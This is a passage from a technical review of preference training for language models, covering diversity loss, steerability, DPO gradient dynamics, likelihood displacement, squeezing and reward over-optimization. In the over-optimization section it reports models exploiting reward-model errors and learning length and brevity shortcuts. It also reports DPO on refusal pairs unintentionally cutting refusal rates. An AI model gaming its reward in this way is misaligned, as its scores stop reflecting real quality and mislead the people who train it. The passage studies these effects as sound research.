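| Stories | −18% | 93% | 97% |

The gain in win rate is not proportional to the diversity lost. On Reddit posts, DPO removed a quarter of the diversity without improving the win rate. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, it removed much more, and the win rate rose sharply. Part of that gain probably made up for a loss during supervised training, because the Instruct model had done worse on these articles than the base model, which won 48% of the time.

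### More varied words, less varied meaning

Embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the Think line's stories, while EAD, which counts different words and phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied wording to say much the same thing. EAD rose on 10 of the 15 tasks between the base model and the final Think model, but fell on XSum and on four mathematics and programming tasks.

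Some of the rise may come from flaws in the base model's text. Base models often keep writing after they have finished an answer, and at low temperatures they tend to repeat themselves. Each answer could run to 32,768 tokens, so a model stuck in a loop would get a very low EAD, and a trained model that stopped on time would look far more varied in its wording. Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, but they report length only as an average over all 13 models for each task, which can't show whether the base model wrote much longer answers than the others.

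NLI diversity changed less than embedding distance on most language tasks. For stories, the NLI score fell from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think and 1.02 in Instruct, on a scale where 1 means that the answers neither entail nor contradict each other. Two unrelated stories would score about 1, but two similar stories with different details might too, so this is weak evidence that the stories remained varied.

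### Removed errors and real narrowing

For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance twice, once among all 16 answers and once among the correct ones. If training only removed errors, the correct answers should be as varied as before. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model, and its last column divides the second fall by the first:

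| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the fall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
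| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Most of the loss on five of the tasks is real narrowing, but on HumanEval nearly all of it comes from removing broken programs. Karouzos and colleagues also report the largest share of real narrowing for IFEval and the smallest for HumanEval, but their shares are lower: 83% for IFEval, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. They may have averaged over prompts or models differently. The discrepancy matters most for MBPP, where it determines whether real narrowing accounts for more or less than half of the loss.

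The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. Measuring the distance among correct answers requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and the base model solved only 14% of the problems (about 23) at least once in 16 attempts. The trained models solved nearly all the problems, so the figure compares the base model's variety on a few easy problems with the trained models' variety on almost the whole test. The paper also lists the base model's average accuracy on HumanEval as 18%, which can't be right if it solved only 14% of the problems at least once, so the two tables must use different grading.

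Narrowing among correct answers reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this majority vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but the final Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Much of that difference arises because a model that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that both solve about 49% of the algebra problems on the first try. The one with about twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7.

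### Data or method

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the Think and Instruct lines to their training data. Think's 2.3 million supervised examples came from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while Instruct's 2.2 million came from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Both lines went through the same sequence of methods, so the researchers infer that narrow data caused Think's early collapse in diversity. They advise developers who value diversity not to rely on one or two teachers.

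The advice is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Only the Think examples contain long reasoning, while Instruct's data include function calls and its DPO stage used additional kinds of preference pairs. Most importantly, the two lines started from different models. Instruct's supervised stage was a second round of training on a model whose outputs had already become less diverse, and Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain its recovery. Nobody knows how much diversity would have remained if the base model had been trained directly on the same data.

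The DPO figures have a similar problem. DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining average embedding distance and 14% of Think's. The difference could come from the preference pairs or from Think having less variety left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues favour the second explanation. Training both supervised models on the same preference pairs could distinguish between the two explanations.

The final results even suggest a cause other than data. The lines ended at 38% and 34% despite their different datasets, and Karouzos and colleagues write in their discussion that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not the final level. In their abstract, they make the much stronger claim that data composition determines the collapse itself. The similar final levels might come from the methods that both lines use, or from their shared ancestor, since every Instruct model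 descends from Think's supervised checkpoint.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them had also learned much less than Instruct and Think. They answered 50–61% of the GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. A model that has barely changed will keep most of its variety, so these results are weak evidence that the training method matters a great deal. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty, as RL-Zero does, may help to preserve diversity, but the reinforcement learning stages of Think and Instruct had no KL penalty either, and Instruct still lost five points in that stage.

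### One temperature for every model

Sampling all models at a temperature of 0.6 keeps the setting consistent but can exaggerate the differences in diversity between them. Suppose one model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another with 90% and 10%. At a temperature of 1, two samples differ 48% of the time for the first model and 18% for the second. At 0.6, the probabilities become 66/34 and 97.5/2.5, and two samples differ 45% of the time for the first model and 5% for the second. The lower temperature barely reduces the first model's variety but removes almost three quarters of the second's.

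Karouzos and colleagues checked the base model at its recommended settings, where its average embedding distance was 0.368 instead of 0.323. They consider this difference too small to explain a 62% loss. But the recommended settings also restrict sampling to a smaller set of likely tokens, so the check didn't isolate the effect of temperature. It also left out the trained models, which a low temperature could affect far more. The order of the checkpoints may well be the same at a temperature of 1, but the exact percentages hold only for 0.6.

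### Think models without the thinking

A Think model might give similar answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the model had to answer without reasoning first. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that changes at inference, when the model generates answers, cannot undo it.

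The paper's summarisation figures contradict the first part of its claim. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. Quality fell at the same time, with win rates dropping from 38% to 13% on Reddit, from 98% to 50% on CNN/DailyMail and from 96% to 74% on XSum, so the extra variety probably includes many bad summaries. On most other tasks, diversity did stay low. The broader claim about inference is also too strong, because verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt, restored much of a DPO-trained model's variety in poems.

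### Similarity that starts in the base model

The supervised stage seems to account for much of the loss in diversity, but Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the base model already contains the narrow answers and that fine-tuning mostly brings them out.

Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of Olmo 3, at a temperature of 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already 0.71 to 0.81. DPO raised it to between 0.80 and 0.84, and reinforcement learning hardly changed it. They describe the increases after supervised fine-tuning as modest. Prompts with very similar answers after one stage also had very similar answers after the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99.

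The increases in similarity look larger when expressed as drops in distance (one minus similarity). In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, similarity rose from 0.706 to 0.802, so distance fell from 0.294 to 0.198, or by about a third. High similarity after supervised fine-tuning is hard to interpret by itself, because answers to the same request share a topic and would be fairly similar even if different people had written them.

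Converting every result to the same form allows a rough comparison of how much diversity the preference stage removed. The table includes Zhang and colleagues' DPO result for poems, from their work on verbalized sampling.

| Source | Model and task | Method | Fall in embedding distance from the supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | OPT, five sizes, Reddit summaries | PPO | 69–87% |
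| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B, poems | DPO | 48% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | DPO | 37% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B and 70B, open-ended requests | DPO | 32–33% |
| Fortier and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B and 32B, open-ended requests | DPO | 13–15% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | DPO | 14% |

Preference training reduced variety in every case, by about 15% to nearly 90%. The embedding models, prompts and temperatures differ between rows, so small gaps mean little. Even for the same model, Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, two studies found reductions of 37% and 15%. The tasks may explain much of that difference, because the 37% figure includes news summaries and a test of reasoning about code, where DPO removed the most variety. On the open-ended tasks in the same study, DPO removed between 5% and 32%.

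Fortier and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning makes outputs similar or reveals a similarity that was already there. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The training metaphors therefore showed the format without suggesting answers. For most topics, the model still produced one comparison more often than any other, such as time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph.

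Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image appeared in 48–92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1–12%. The model did not learn an implausible food image, such as time as a sandwich, at all, even though every pass through the data included the example. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up limits that claim, because the model did learn the food metaphor for time when the data contained five to seven copies.

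The base models could also converge without fine-tuning. When the prompt began with a cheerful assistant-style phrase ("Sure! Happy to help."), the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. The images were more varied with a plain prompt. Convergence was also weaker on other topics. For example, the most common image for hope appeared in only about a third of answers.

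This fits the theory that training multiplies the reference model's preferences. But a base model has more than one set of preferences to amplify. The favourite image sometimes changed after fine-tuning, and it also depended on the examples in the prompt. Llama chose a river or a thief 99% of the time when given three conventional metaphors, but only 29% of the time when given three less conventional ones. Fine-tuning therefore helps to select which pattern dominates, and better data might select a broader one. The experiments cover only one kind of creative request, which Fortier and colleagues chose because models were known to converge on it.

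These results make the stage percentages for Olmo 3 harder to interpret. A base model's diversity depends on the prompt, and an assistant-like prompt can reduce it considerably. Some of the 62% that Think lost in supervised fine-tuning may therefore be diversity that the base model would also have lost with the right prompt.

### The chat template

The format of the prompt also affects the output diversity of finished models. Chat software wraps each request in a template with markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared this template with the bare instruction in five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, keeping the weights and sampling settings the same.

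Models gave more varied answers to the bare instruction than to the templated one in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For stories from WritingPrompts, embedding distance was 18–37% higher without the template. On another story task, removing the template doubled the distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.19 to 0.38. When Yun and colleagues asked for 1,024 random news items, the templated answers were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced sports, health and politics. Raising the temperature did not make the templated answers as varied as those from the bare instruction.

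The special markers are only part of the cause, since replacing them with meaningless strings, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only some of the variety. Yun and colleagues suggest that any dialogue-like structure triggers behavior learned in instruction tuning. Consistent with this, the template lowered the entropy of the first tokens, which set the direction of the response early. The effect does not require preference training, because it also appeared in a version of Tülu 3, one of the five models, that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

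Leaving out the template has drawbacks. Yun and colleagues also found that models did worse on GSM8K and IFEval when the format at inference did not match the one used in training. Their diversity scores don't measure quality, so the added variety may include answers that ignore the request. The size of the effect still matters for every comparison between stages, because trained models usually receive a chat template and base models do not. Part of a measured loss of diversity can therefore come from the template.

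### When asking no longer helps

A model that gives one view by default may still serve people with other views if it can switch when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training preserves this ability, which they call steerability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six such values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side and tested both copies on new questions as training progressed.

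The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on almost every neutral question well before the end of the first pass through the data. With further training they also became less steerable, meaning they were worse at giving the opposite answer when the prompt asked for it. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and at a given number of steps a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further. Steerability also fell on topics absent from training and, later, in free-form answers.

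When Dierking and colleagues asked the models which option matched a described view, the models failed on most of the same questions they had failed when asked to answer from that view, so most of those earlier failures were not refusals. A little extra training on the recognition task alone raised both recognition and steerability in Llama 3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the model largely kept its trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to reach rather than erased it. Dierking and colleagues note that some of the improvement may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

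Each run pushed the model towards one side of a single value. In most runs the data favoured that side on every question, but for some RLHF runs Dierking and colleagues flipped the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. Commercial training usually combines many objectives and values, so the experiment doesn't show how much steerability commercial models have lost. It does show that two models can look equally narrow when a test samples only their default answers, even though only one of them can still argue the opposite side on request. The stage-by-stage figures for Olmo 3 and the Reddit summaries can't distinguish between two such models.

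## What training stability means and how runs fail

Papers on preference optimization use the word "stable" for at least four properties, and a run can have some of them without the others.

| Property | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| No divergence | Whether loss, reward and answer length stay in a normal range throughout the run |
| No late degradation | Reward, accuracy or win rate on held-out prompts, and the log-probability of chosen answers, at successive checkpoints |
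| Similar results across seeds and settings | The spread of final scores over several random seeds, learning rates or betas |
| Tolerance of mislabelled pairs | The fall in quality after researchers flip a known share of the labels |

Training can go smoothly with every seed and still make good answers less likely. Much recent work on DPO is about this problem, which follows from the form of the loss.

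### What the DPO gradient controls

Let Δ be the amount by which training has widened the log-probability gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, so that the DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(*z*) is −σ(−*z*), and the reference probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-c\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad c=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta),\qquad g^{\pm}=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)$$

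A gradient step of size η moves the parameters by η*c*(*g*⁺ − *g*⁻). To first order, the two log-probabilities change by

$$\delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+)=\eta c\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big),\qquad \delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)=\eta c\,\big(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the margin grows by η*c*‖*g*⁺ − *g*⁻‖², which is never negative. But the probability of the chosen answer falls whenever *g*⁺·*g*⁻ exceeds ‖*g*⁺‖², which can happen when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways.

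Suppose the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 15 during training and the rejected answer's falls by 40. The margin has grown by 25, so at a beta of 0.1 the loss on this pair drops from 0.69 to 0.08, even though the chosen answer has become about three million (e¹⁵) times less likely. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 12.5 and the rejected one had lost 12.5.

Such falls in log-probability can look worse than they are. In a 100-token answer, a fall of 15 makes each token about 14% less likely on average. The damage depends on which responses became more likely instead, and these may be better wordings of the same answer.

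Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive the same dynamics but wrongly state that the gap in plain probability between the chosen and rejected answers can never shrink. If the chosen answer falls from 50% to 25% and the rejected one from 0.01% to 0.0025%, the log margin grows while the plain gap halves.

The coefficient *c* also suggests why mislabelled pairs can do disproportionate harm. It is about 20 times larger for a pair with βΔ = −3 than for one with βΔ = +3. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and the model has learned the true preferences firmly enough that βΔ is +3 for correctly labelled pairs and −3 for mislabelled ones. If the gradients are otherwise of similar size, the wrong labels affect the update about as much as all the correct ones combined.

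### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work attributed the drop in the preferred answer's probability to small models, long answers or large datasets. Razin and colleagues produced the drop without long answers or large datasets. They trained models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from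 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the dot product of this vector with the token's unembedding **W**, a fixed-length vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifts the hidden embedding in the direction **W**_No − **W**_Never, which raises or lowers every other token's score according to how well its unembedding aligns with that direction.

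To illustrate the problem, suppose each vector is a single number that measures negativity, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". The direction is 2 − 3 = −1, so one unit of movement changes the three scores by −2, −3 and +2. The score for "No" falls less than the score for "Never", as intended, but the score for "Yes" rises, so the model learns to be less negative.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings over all positions, which gives a vector *H*⁺ for the chosen answer and *H*⁻ for the rejected one. They then define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

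$$\text{CHES}=H^+\!\cdot H^--\|H^+\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition under which the chosen answer loses probability, with embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers' log-probability fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. The number of edits separating the two texts in a pair did not predict the fall.

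Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, the rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so the model was mostly comparing similar answers, like "No" and "Never".

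Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability also prevented it, but raised refusals less. The problem returned when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept, so the filter has to discard most of the data.

### Squeezing

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related effect that bears more directly on diversity. Lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely shifts probability towards whatever output the model gives the highest probability. They use this squeezing effect to explain why even the desired answers become less likely when DPO runs for too long.

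The effect comes from the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, so it appears even in the earlier simplified model where each answer has one adjustable score, *z*. A step of size η that lowers the log-probability of answer *y* changes the scores by

$$z_y\to z_y-\eta(1-p_y),\qquad z_k\to z_k+\eta\,p_k\quad\text{for every other answer }k$$

Every other answer gains in proportion to its current probability, so the gap between the most probable answer and the rest widens. The table shows how the probabilities of four answers change when η = 1.

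| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| After one step against A | 44% | 44% | 12% | 0.01% |
| After one step against D | 68% | 25% | 7% | 0.002% |
| After five steps against D | 97% | 2.6% | 0.4% | almost 0 |

Pushing down D, which the model hardly ever gave, concentrates probability, whereas pushing down the most likely answer spreads it out. After five steps against D, the chance that two samples differ falls from 54% to 6%, even though the data contain no comparisons among A, B and C. Squeezing can therefore reduce variety among answers that the data don't rank, in addition to any effect of the exponent 1/β at the optimum.

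DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. With one-token answers and independent scores, this would cancel the effect exactly, because the two pushes together would raise one score, lower another and leave the rest unchanged. With longer answers, the cancellation fails once the two texts diverge, because the rejected answer's tokens then follow a context that the chosen answer never reaches, and only the downward push acts there.

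Squeezing happens when the rejected answer is one the model would rarely write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a 2025 paper on models that process images as well as text, reaches the same conclusion and calls these answers easy negatives. One advantage of online training may be that the model writes both answers itself, so the rejected one is usually not so unlikely.

Jian and colleagues tested a version of the effect on the question "11 × 12 = ?". They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to prefer five correct answers to five wrong ones and left the model's most likely answer out of the data. The preferred answers gained probability, but so did the omitted one. Jian and colleagues also argue that when a chosen answer loses probability, most of it goes to the model's most likely answer. That can't happen when the chosen answer is already the most likely one, as in the "No" and "Never" experiment,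 where "No" had a probability of 85% and lost probability to its opposite. Displacement can therefore either narrow a model's answers or spread them over new ones, and a fall in the chosen answer's log-probability isn't enough to tell which has happened.

### Gradient-Gated DPO

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) looked for squeezing in Pythia-410M, a small open model, after DPO on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. The log-probability of chosen answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers by 26.35, while the log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85.

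Their remedy, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a rejected answer once that answer has become unlikely. The gate *g* depends on *s*, the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-g\,r^-]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big)$$

Here *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the two log-ratios to the reference model, and training treats *g* as a constant. The gate is 0.99 when *s* is 0.20, 0.5 when *s* is 0.10, and 0.08 when *s* is 0.05. A second version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities instead of their mean.

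The gate can also strengthen the push in favour of the chosen answer, and this effect may matter more. Consider the pair whose log-ratios are −15 and −40, with a beta of 0.1 and a gate of 0.1. In ordinary DPO, the margin inside the loss is −15 + 40 = 25, so the pair counts as nearly solved and its coefficient *c* is only 0.0076. With the gate, the margin is −15 + 4 = −11, and *c* rises to 0.075. The push against the rejected answer, *g* times *c*, hardly changes, but the push in favour of the chosen answer becomes ten times stronger. Late in training, the gate therefore acts much like an added supervised term.

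The table shows changes in log-probability on HH-RLHF compared with the supervised model. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs, IPO trains toward a fixed margin, and Cal-DPO sets a target for each answer's log-ratio.

| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
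| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Gate-DPO and Cal-DPO both stop the fall, although Cal-DPO has no gate. Mouiche and Bahi treat a small change in the last column as a sign of health. This is debatable because the unrelated text includes shuffled words and answers to other questions, and a model should assign low probability to such text. The column also doesn't show what happened to other good answers to the same prompt.

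The problem also varies greatly between models. On HH-RLHF, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, DPO raised it by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. With the gate, the chosen log-probability rose in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The size of the effect is uncertain even for a single model. In a sensitivity test in the same paper, with the same training budget, Pythia's chosen log-probability fell by 4.84 under DPO instead of 11.90.

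The evidence that answers improved is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated and ungated models on 30 prompts, twice each, and chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in 32 comparisons. Sixty verdicts without ties can't produce either percentage, so the description of the test must be wrong somewhere. Both kinds of model also often fell into loops. The DPO model won on one prompt with a description of the sea that repeated the word "flat" more than 50 times.

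### Losses that hold up the chosen answer

Jian and colleagues' own remedy, Stable Preference Optimization, keeps supervised training going during DPO. It adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\mathcal{L}^{*}_{\text{SFT}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \|g^-\|-\|g^+\|\big)\big]$$

The first penalises the model for moving away from the best supervised loss it could reach, which the program estimates with a few extra supervised steps in each round. The second penalises pairs in which the rejected answer has the larger gradient. When ‖*g*⁺‖ is larger than ‖*g*⁻‖, the equations above guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely, but the rejected one may become more likely too. The second penalty therefore doesn't ensure that rejected answers become less likely, although Jian and colleagues describe it as a guard against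 raising them.

After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% on GSM8K. DPO lowered its accuracy to 35.4%, while Stable Preference Optimization raised it to 49.3%. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, the three figures were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. Part of the gain from Stable Preference Optimization may come from the extra supervised training. The method also won more comparisons than DPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

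Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, replace the loss altogether. With ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the ratios of each answer's probability to its reference probability, their version is

$$\log\Big(1+\frac{1}{\rho^+}\Big)+\tfrac12\log(1+\rho^+)+\tfrac12\log(1+\rho^-)$$

The loss now has terms that depend only on the chosen answer. Setting their derivative to zero gives ρ⁺ = 2, so the loss is lowest when the chosen answer is twice as likely as under the reference model, regardless of the rejected answer's probability. Lv and colleagues report that this loss reduces the late decline in the chosen answer's probability and matches or beats other methods on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

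### Code and optimizer settings

Some runs fail because of implementation details. Huang and colleagues documented more than 20 such details in their 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts, and several of them affect whether PPO works at all.

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so two calculations of the same probability differ. PPO divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and this ratio should be 1 before the first update. Dropout makes both the ratio and the KL penalty unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned it off.

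Another concerns unfinished summaries. The reward model had learned to score a summary only at the token that marks its end, so a summary without that token has no meaningful score. Giving such summaries a fixed reward of −1 solves this and discourages rambling. Huang and colleagues also started PPO's estimate of the expected score from the reward model instead of from scratch, which improves the first updates.

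DPO has fewer parts but can still fail abruptly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and found that a larger epsilon in the Adam optimizer made this less common. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, *m*, by a running estimate of its typical size:

$$\text{step}=\text{learning rate}\times\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

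Adam's epsilon (ε) prevents division by zero, but it also affects how large a step Adam takes when gradients are tiny. If a parameter's gradient stays at 10⁻⁶, an ε of 10⁻⁸ gives a step of 99% of the learning rate, nearly as large as for a gradient a thousand times bigger. An ε of 10⁻⁴ reduces the step to 1%. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that small values of ε cause noisy updates where the loss is nearly flat. DPO may be especially prone to this because *c* shrinks as the margins grow, which shrinks the gradients, and Adam then scales them back up.

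This observation comes from tuning rather than a controlled comparison. They used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics but kept 10⁻⁸ for instruction following, where they limited the size of the gradients more tightly instead. Online DPO on mathematics was also more prone to collapse when they did not regularly update the reference model. Answers became very short and accuracy fell.

### Reward over-optimization

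RLHF can also fail while the reward keeps rising, because a model trained for long enough learns to exploit the reward model's errors. The reward doesn't reflect the resulting drop in quality, so detecting it requires a judge that wasn't used in training.

Two of Huang and colleagues' four PPO runs with their smallest model, which has one billion parameters, ended with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 from the supervised model. At their beta of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward, but these runs still scored higher on the full objective than the others. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text had no spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". The smallest reward model was probably the cause, because it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, which is worse than chance,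 while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

A more recent example is milder but follows the same pattern. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following runs, answers generally grew longer because the reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Training on the reward model's scores alone also lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing in problems with checkable answers raised accuracy to 57.3% without lowering results on chat benchmarks.

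Training on problems with checkable answers removes the need for a learned reward model, but the model can still learn shortcuts. In the mathematics runs that collapsed, short answers were more likely to be correct at the start, and training shortened the model's answers until accuracy fell.

### Stable runs that still lose variety

Preventing squeezing should preserve some variety, since squeezing concentrates probability, but none of the results above shows that it does. Mouiche and Bahi measured entropy only in a toy classifier. Their results for language models, like the main results of Jian and colleagues, are log-probabilities, accuracy and win rates. This lack of evidence about variety also matters for TBPO, a token-level method whose developers claim better stability.

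In the closest evidence, entropy collapsed during DPO even without the displacement that the new losses aim to prevent. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked next-token entropy during training on mathematics. It fell substantially in online and semi-online DPO and in GRPO, even when answer length stayed stable and accuracy improved. The log-probability of chosen answers, which drops under displacement, did not fall much in the DPO runs. Adding a supervised term for the chosen answer, a common stabiliser, helped neither reward nor entropy. A direct bonus for entropy was hard to tune.

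Entropy fell less in instruction following, and next-token entropy is an imperfect measure of how much whole answers differ. But the result fits the theory that, with a small beta, the best model under the RLHF objective produces a narrow range of answers. A more stable run may reach that model more reliably. Stabilising a run can save only the variety that squeezing would have destroyed, and these studies don't measure what share of the lost variety that is.

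## Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

Making training more stable does not change the narrow optimum it moves toward, so some researchers change that optimum by altering the KL penalty. f-DPO replaces the KL divergence with a different one, while H-DPO, Soft Preference Learning and quality-constrained entropy maximization weight entropy separately. These methods can make answers more varied, but so can a higher sampling temperature, which needs no retraining. They are useful only if they lose less quality than a higher temperature does for the same gain in variety.

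### Reading a trade-off curve

Most methods have a setting, such as beta or the temperature, that trades alignment quality for diversity. Plotting both at several values of the setting gives a trade-off curve. A new method improves on the baseline's trade-off if it gives more diversity at the same quality, or better quality at the same diversity. If its results fall on the baseline's curve, the user could have got the same results by adjusting the baseline's setting.

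Comparing a new method with DPO at only one temperature doesn't show whether the method is better than raising DPO's temperature. Suppose DPO at a temperature of 1 has a win rate of 60% and an embedding distance of 0.20, while the new method has a win rate of 57% and a distance of 0.26. Suppose DPO also reaches a distance of 0.26 at a temperature of 1.2. If its win rate there is 58%, the new method is one point worse, but if it is 52%, the new method is five points better.

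The baseline therefore needs a sweep over temperature and beta, ideally varying both together. It also needs as many attempts as the new method, because the best of five noisy results tends to beat a single one. The comparison should measure quality and diversity on the same sampled answers. Otherwise, a temperature that ruins the text can appear to increase diversity with no loss of quality.

### Other divergences in the DPO loss

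Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to a family of penalties called *f*-divergences. Let *u* be the ratio of an answer's probability to its reference probability, and let *f* be a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. The penalty is then

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(u),\qquad u=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

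At the optimum, every answer satisfies *r* = β*f*′(*u*) + λ, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, as *Z*(*x*) did before:

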